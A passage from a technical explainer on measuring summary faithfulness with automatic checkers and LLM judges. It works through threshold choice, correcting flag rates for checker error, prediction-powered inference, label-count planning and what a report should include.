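| 0.5 | 21 of 30 | 17 of 170 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 27 of 30 | 68 of 170 | 0.50 | 28% |

For comparing systems, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds because it has the highest Youden's J, shown in the fourth column. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that if a checker has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate on two systems, the difference between their flag rates is the true difference multiplied by J. At 0.5, a true gap of ten points appears as six. The threshold with the highest J also has the highest balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing between checkers too. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three checkers 75.2% of the time, against 61.7% for F1.

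Screening is different. A hospital might prefer 0.7 and accept the extra reading, while someone who discards flagged summaries unread might prefer 0.3.

The other half of the labels is for measuring how well the chosen threshold works. If it catches 17 of 30 errors there, the catch rate to report is 57%, not the 70% (21 of 30) from the half used to choose it. Both figures are rough, since 21 of 30 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 52% to 83%.

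### Correcting a flag rate

Suppose a checker flags 12% of system A's summaries and 10% of system B's. Hand labels show that it wrongly flags 5% of the faithful summaries from either system. It catches 70% of A's unfaithful summaries but only 40% of B's, whose errors are subtler.

The share of summaries flagged, $p$, has two parts. If $\theta$ is the true share of unfaithful summaries, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

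$$p=c\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{c-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for LLM judges. For A it gives (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 10.8%, and for B (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 14.3%. The raw scores therefore rank the systems wrongly. Out of 1,000 summaries from each system, the counts would be:

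| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 108 | 143 |
| of which the checker flags | 75 | 57 |
| Faithful summaries | 892 | 857 |
| of which the checker flags | 45 | 43 |
| All flags | 120 | 100 |

The correction works only with separate rates for each system. If the user pooled the labels and used the average catch rate of 55% for both, the formula would give 14% for A and 10% for B. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would have doubled.

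*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example from real data in which two models answered biology exam questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at grading that model's answers. Correcting the verdicts with the judge's error rates measured on only one of the models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero.

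The formula also fails when $c$ is close to $f$, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged nothing, and notes that no correction can then bound the true error rate until people read some of the outputs.

### How precise the corrected rates are

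The corrected rate has three sources of uncertainty: the flag rate, the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{(c-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{c(1-c)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of summaries that only the checker has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of hand-labelled faithful and unfaithful summaries. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for small samples.

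Suppose the checker alone has scored 1,000 summaries per system, and people have also labelled a random 200 others from each. The table shows the 95% margins from this formula and from two alternatives:

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±6.3 points | ±12.1 points |
| Share of errors in the 200 hand-labelled summaries | ±4.3 points | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points | ±4.5 points |

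In this example, the correction formula gives wider margins than ignoring the checker and counting errors in the labelled sample. This can also happen in other cases. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that correctly classifies 90% of faithful outputs and 90% of unfaithful ones improves on the same number of human labels only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Error rates in summarisation are often below 17%.

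The formula is most useful when the labelled set is not a random sample, for instance because the user deliberately collected extra errors. It still works if the catch and false-alarm rates are the same in the labelled set and the new summaries. That may be true of the same system's next batch, but it often isn't true of a different system's summaries.

If several summaries share an article, their errors may be related, which would make the margin from the variance formula too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with a bootstrap. In this example, the user would resample articles with all their summaries, recalculate the flag rate, draw new catch and false-alarm rates with a spread that reflects the number of labels, and apply the correction. The interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 such results.

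### Combining a few labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the checker only to adjust them. In its tuned form, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of labelled summaries that people found unfaithful, and each $\bar f$ is the checker's flag rate on one of the two sets. Suppose people find errors in 22 of the 200 labelled summaries from A, or 11%. The checker flags 13% of those 200 but only 12% of the other 1,000, so the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average. With $\lambda$ at its best value here, about 0.49, the estimate falls from 11% to 10.5%.

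The value of $\lambda$ depends on how closely the checker's flags follow the labels. If the checker is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the human estimate barely changes, whereas the correction formula would divide by a number near zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the corrected one in large samples. The labelled summaries must be a random sample of the same outputs, or the estimate will be biased. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, tightened the intervals further by dividing the data into groups. A user could, for example, put news articles and meeting transcripts in separate groups.

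### How many labels

With human labels alone, measuring an error rate near 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 labels, compared with 380 for 3 points and 860 for 2 points. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that adding a large set of automatic scores reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the scores and the labels. In the example, the reduction is 38% for A and 17% for B.

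Measuring the catch rate takes more labels, because only unfaithful summaries count toward it. Estimating A's 70% catch rate to within 10 points requires about 80 unfaithful summaries, and a random sample would need about 750 summaries to contain that many. The user can label extra flagged summaries to find errors faster, but must then weight the results to match the true proportions of flagged and unflagged summaries.

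Comparing systems is even harder, because a study needs about 1,390 labels per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3.5-point difference between A and B at the usual 5% significance level. Prediction-powered inference reduces this to about 1,020 if there are many more scored summaries than labelled ones.

Labelling summaries of the same articles for both systems can further reduce the number of labels needed, because differences between easy and hard articles cancel out. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of prediction-powered comparisons on six translation datasets by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. They also warn that the standard significance test can give too many false positives when there are few labels, and offer a permutation test for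 this case.

### When a metric beats a small human study

A small human study has no systematic bias, but chance can easily reverse its result. With 50 labels per system, it would put A and B in the wrong order about 30% of the time. If the checker caught 70% of the errors from both systems, running it on 1,000 summaries from each would give the right order about 93% of the time, as often as a human study with about 400 labels per system. But its actual catch rates are 70% and 40%, so the same test would give the wrong order about 92% of the time, and scoring more summaries would raise that percentage.

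So a metric can beat a small human study if its mistakes affect both systems about equally, which is most plausible for two versions of one system. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, found that BERTScore was as accurate at picking the better of two translation systems as 600 human judgements per system. But on the summaries in SummEval, no metric they tested came close to the experts at any number of judgements. The paper gives the error rate of the best one, ROUGE, as 22% of system pairs in one place and 29% in another. The test averaged four qualities and included no faithfulness checker, so it doesn't show how a newer checker would compare.

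### What to report

A published result should let a reader repeat the measurement and see which quality it measured. For system A, a report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | name, model, software version and, for an LLM judge, the full prompt |
| Settings | whole article against each sentence; threshold 0.5, set on 200 separate summaries |
| Faithfulness | 10.5% of summaries unfaithful; 95% interval 7.0% to 14.0%; prediction-powered, from 200 labels and 1,000 further scores |
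| Checker's errors | catches 70%, false alarms 5%, each with its interval and measured on A's own summaries |
| Informativeness | share of essential points covered, with the list of points or the rubric |
| Length and copying | average number of words, share of words copied from the article |

The version matters because the same name can refer to different calculations, as with QuestEval. Faithfulness and informativeness have separate rows so that a good result on one doesn't hide a problem with the other.

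Fiedler adds that a report should state whether the scores are corrected, whether the systems share one set of catch and false-alarm rates, and which sources of random variation the interval covers. If the checker's accuracy is low or differs between the systems, the conclusion should be weaker. The best estimate is that B's error rate is 3.5 points higher than A's, but the margin is ±5.7 points even with prediction-powered inference, so 200 labels per system don't establish which is better.
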